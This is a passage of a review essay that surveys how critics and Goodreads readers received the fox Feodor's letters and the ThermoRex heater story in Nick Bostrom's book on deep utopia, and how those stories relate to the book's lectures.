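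ThermoRex eventually becomes far more intelligent than its trustees. It leaves them alone, although by then it could presumably guess what would be good for them better than they ever guessed what would be good for a heater.

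## What reviewers and readers made of the stories

Several reviewers who read both stories preferred the heater's story to Feodor's, which drew the harshest comments. None of them wrote much about either, since they also had hundreds of pages of philosophy to cover. Alexander gives each story one paragraph. Davis, in Arena Magazine, gives each a single sentence and doesn't judge them.

### Complaints that the fox letters are dull

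Clegg found the letters "deeply tedious" and skipped much of them to avoid falling asleep. He compared reading the lectures to walking through mud, but he wanted to reach the end. The investor Steve Jurvetson, writing on steve.blog, called the animal episodes "pure filler" and said they were best skipped, and like Clegg he doesn't mention the story about the heater.

The reviewers even disagree about how long the letters are. Jurvetson complains of interruptions that often last 20 to 40 pages, which fits Richard Ngo's estimate that the woodland creatures take up a quarter of the book. Alexander estimates that all the letters together take up about 50 pages, or roughly a tenth of the book.

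Jurvetson is impatient with the lectures too. He thinks Bostrom could have made his case in well under 50 pages, and he tells readers to skip the first 118. Those pages include the lecturer's discussion of Malthus, with the granary argument on pages 25 and 26 and the argument about settling space on page 56. Readers who skip them but read the letters anyway will miss the part of the lectures that best explains the problem Feodor faces.

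Alexander defends the interruptions, arguing that it is hard to get people through a long philosophy book and that the friends and the animals provided "a nice distraction". He calls the form a good decision, "albeit weird". The Spectator Australia's reviewer guesses that Bostrom meant the letters as a *trou normand*, the glass of spirits that diners in Normandy drink between heavy courses to revive their appetite. This defence depends on readers finding the letters lighter than the lectures, and Clegg plainly did not find them so.

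### Lessons that are hard to find

Ngo found the stories rather esoteric and had trouble extracting straightforward lessons from them. Alexander could see only "the vaguest of connections" between the fox's letters and the main text, though he thought the intended lesson of the heater story was more obvious. On Goodreads, James got little out of the "weird parables", and another reader finished the book still wondering why Bostrom had put a fairytale in it.

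Malthus is at least one fairly clear connection between the fable and the lectures. The Goodreads reviewer benny b. noticed it, despite saying that they missed almost all of the fable's symbolism. Others may have overlooked it because of how the book is arranged. The lecturer discusses Malthusian population growth on Monday, but the letters continue until Thursday, when they follow a lecture mostly about boredom. A reader who expects each batch of letters to illustrate that day's lecture could easily conclude that the letters are unrelated to the argument.

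Some readers enjoyed the book's ambiguity. benny b. loved its loose ends and compared it to *The Pale King*, the novel David Foster Wallace left unfinished at his death. Alexander thought Bostrom was playing up his cult status by writing a mystical text with hidden secrets, and half expected a final twist in which the woodland animals turned out to be running everything as a simulation.

Bostrom might sympathize with such readers. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), he suggested that people with extremely long lives might not want all their questions answered at once. "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity", he said, and people might save some of it for a special occasion, like a rare champagne. He was talking about the eternal questions of philosophy, not his own fables. A mystery is also only worth saving if there is something to discover, and readers of the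 letters have little to guide them. Longer interpretations are hard to find, and Bostrom seldom offers one. *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, by Raskin, covers his diet, his taste in music and his stand-up comedy, but not Feodor. The topics listed for an interview by Wright (2024) include golf and virtual reality, but none of the stories.

### Why the heater is more popular

Ngo's favourite story was "The Exaltation of ThermoRex". The Spectator Australia's reviewer called it "superb", compared it to Voltaire's philosophical tales, and wanted a publisher to release it as a separate small book for Christmas. The same reviewer had no objection to the Feodor letters, describing them as "Watership Down with bonus existentialism", a reference to Richard Adams's novel about rabbits looking for a new home.

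Some readers on Goodreads were just as keen. Jacob Williams said the story of ThermoRex, the heater, was easily the best part. Another reviewer thought it arguably worth the price and effort of the whole book. Ryan thought the book was bad in basically every way except for this story, though he complained that Bostrom had wasted most of its potential. But Adam did not care about "the little heater" and wasn't sure what the point was.

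The heater story is easier to follow than Feodor's letters. Most of its plot follows from a one-sentence premise. The trustees have to do something with the money, and readers can try to solve their problem before finding out what they do. The story comes in one piece and ends with a question that anyone can argue about. Feodor's letters come in four batches separated by long lectures, so readers have to keep recalling where the story left off. His aim of ending misery is also so broad that readers have little idea what to expect next.

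The heater story is also much like an ordinary philosophical thought experiment. Bostrom takes a familiar arrangement, a trust for somebody's benefit, and changes only the beneficiary. His readers are probably used to such cases, but they may be less used to reading a novella in letters for its philosophy.

Part of the difference may come from who reaches each story. The letters begin on Monday, whereas the heater story starts around page 366. Readers who disliked Bostrom's style could have given up long before then, so those who reached ThermoRex were probably more patient.

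### Whether the parts belong together

The Spectator Australia's reviewer couldn't fault any single part of the book but didn't think the parts worked together. The reviewer, who would have separated the philosophy from the jokes, said Bostrom had "jammed four or perhaps five books" into one volume.

Bostrom seems to have anticipated this criticism. He apologizes for "the hodgepodge", and after the Dean cancels the last lecture, the fictional students complain that the meaning of life "got lost in the literary upholstery", a remark that Chace quotes in his review. The joke is good, but readers who agree with the students will still want to know why Bostrom didn't cut some of the literary material.

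Hammerton calls the book's unusual approach "a worthwhile but not wholly successful experiment", a verdict that covers the meandering lectures as well as the fiction. He mostly enjoyed the playfulness and wit, but sometimes leaned towards agreeing with those who would call the book bloated and say that a more focused version could be a third as long. Ngo estimates that the lectures fill half the book, so reaching that length would mean cutting them as well as the fiction. Hammerton also regrets that the book has no conventional conclusion explaining its point, which he blames on the experimental form. He describes the assigned readings as standalone pieces, often allegorical, but doesn't discuss the fox or the heater.

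Bostrom has given some reasons for writing this way. According to Kirkus Reviews, the structure let him put some distance between himself and his ideas about utopia and attack them from different perspectives. He also hoped that humour would make difficult material more accessible, and he insisted that he hadn't "dumbed" anything down. In the interview with Raskin, he described being able to look at yourself as though somebody else were caricaturing you. That fits the pompous lecturer better than it fits Feodor. But the point about distance applies quite well to the letters, where Pignolius can argue that nobody will ever fix the world and Feodor can try anyway, without the lecturer having to say who is right.

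Some critics ask for things that are already in the stories, which is a better reason to keep them. The economist Robin Hanson, in a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, objects that Bostrom has imagined utopia for people much like himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies". Hanson complains that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having as many descendants as there are stars in the sky. But one of Feodor's allies considers it his moral duty to father as many young as possible. Hanson doesn't mention him or any other character in the stories, although he quotes another part of Jurvetson's review.

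Davis mentions the ally, but she also writes in Arena Magazine that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans could fare at technological maturity. Just two paragraphs earlier, she describes ThermoRex, a heater that learns to speak and becomes famous. ThermoRex doesn't fully answer her objection, since the trustees don't seem to live in a solved world, but it is odd that she doesn't consider the heater when making it. McCluskey similarly criticizes the book's treatment of Malthus without considering the letters. These critics may have good reasons for finding the stories inadequate, but they don't give them.

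### The missing story about utopia

Alexander's biggest complaint is that Bostrom didn't write fiction set in a deep utopia, which he says the book was "crying out" for. He calls the stories Bostrom does tell "perfectly-fine", but says they take place elsewhere and illustrate none of Bostrom's principles. That last criticism is a little unfair to the heater story, since Alexander himself thought its lesson fairly obvious.

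The first half is a more serious objection. If people could live happy and meaningful lives in a solved world, someone should be able to write a story about such a life that present-day readers would recognize as happy and meaningful. Alexander isn't sure he could. He can imagine the sports, communities and rituals, but not how a world without limitations would fit together.

He does suggest that a bored posthuman could spend a century as Napoleon, with the dull parts of Napoleon's life removed and little or no memory of any other existence. That would make a good story, but most of the excitement would come from the character's not knowing that he lived in utopia.

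Stories usually need someone who wants something and might not get it, which is part of the difficulty. Davis reports that Bostrom acknowledges how hard it is to write about a world that would break every narrative convention. She thinks he often settles for evoking the feeling of a life without wants or suspense. In a passage that Jurvetson quotes on steve.blog, Bostrom replies more directly that "interesting times" are often horrible for the people living through them, while an uneventful future could be a great place to live. A dull story might therefore describe an excellent life. This doesn't fully answer Alexander, who wanted readers to recognize the life as happy and meaningful, not necessarily to find it exciting.

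Bostrom may think he has already written a small part of the missing story. He told Kirkus Reviews that Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix, with their lectures and long conversations, live somewhat as he might want people to live without work. "You could almost see it as a fragment of utopia", he said. Their life is appealing, but it mainly addresses the worry about shallow redundancy. The friends still learn by listening to a lecturer, and their university can't keep the lights on. Alexander wanted to know what people would do once machines had also removed the need to study.

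Bostrom's taste in reading may partly explain why he wrote about a forest and a heater rather than a future civilization. He told Raskin that many of his friends and colleagues love science fiction, but he has never really been that into it.

### Verdicts on the book as a whole

Opinions of the book don't always match opinions of the stories. Clegg called the book a "magnificent failure" and gave it three stars, but he was glad to have read it.

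Jurvetson's main objections on steve.blog are to the book's view of the technological future rather than to the fox stories. He doubts that a civilization could ever reach technological maturity, because every new idea combines earlier ones and the number of possible combinations keeps growing. He also expects powerful AI to arrive long before anyone can edit a human brain with precision. Until then, people would have to find a purpose without being able to adjust their own feelings, and he thinks Bostrom says too little about that period. Hanson objects to the book's focus. In a future full of vastly more capable creatures, he would rather know what they would do than how someone like himself would pass the time.

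McCluskey thinks that Bostrom is the wrong person to pioneer a new style of writing and that nearly all readers will find the book too long. He recommends reading only the Tuesday and Wednesday chapters, where he found the most valuable ideas. Those chapters contain two of the four batches of fox letters, so readers who followed his advice would miss the other two batches and all of ThermoRex's story.

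On Goodreads, 467 of 810 ratings were four or five stars, but each rating covers the lectures and the fiction together, so they don't show how popular either story is. The prizes that Bostrom lists on his website are also for the whole book. They include the PenCraft award for fiction, a 2025 American Legacy Book Award for cross-genre nonfiction, and an honourable mention in religion and spirituality from the Royal Dragonfly awards.
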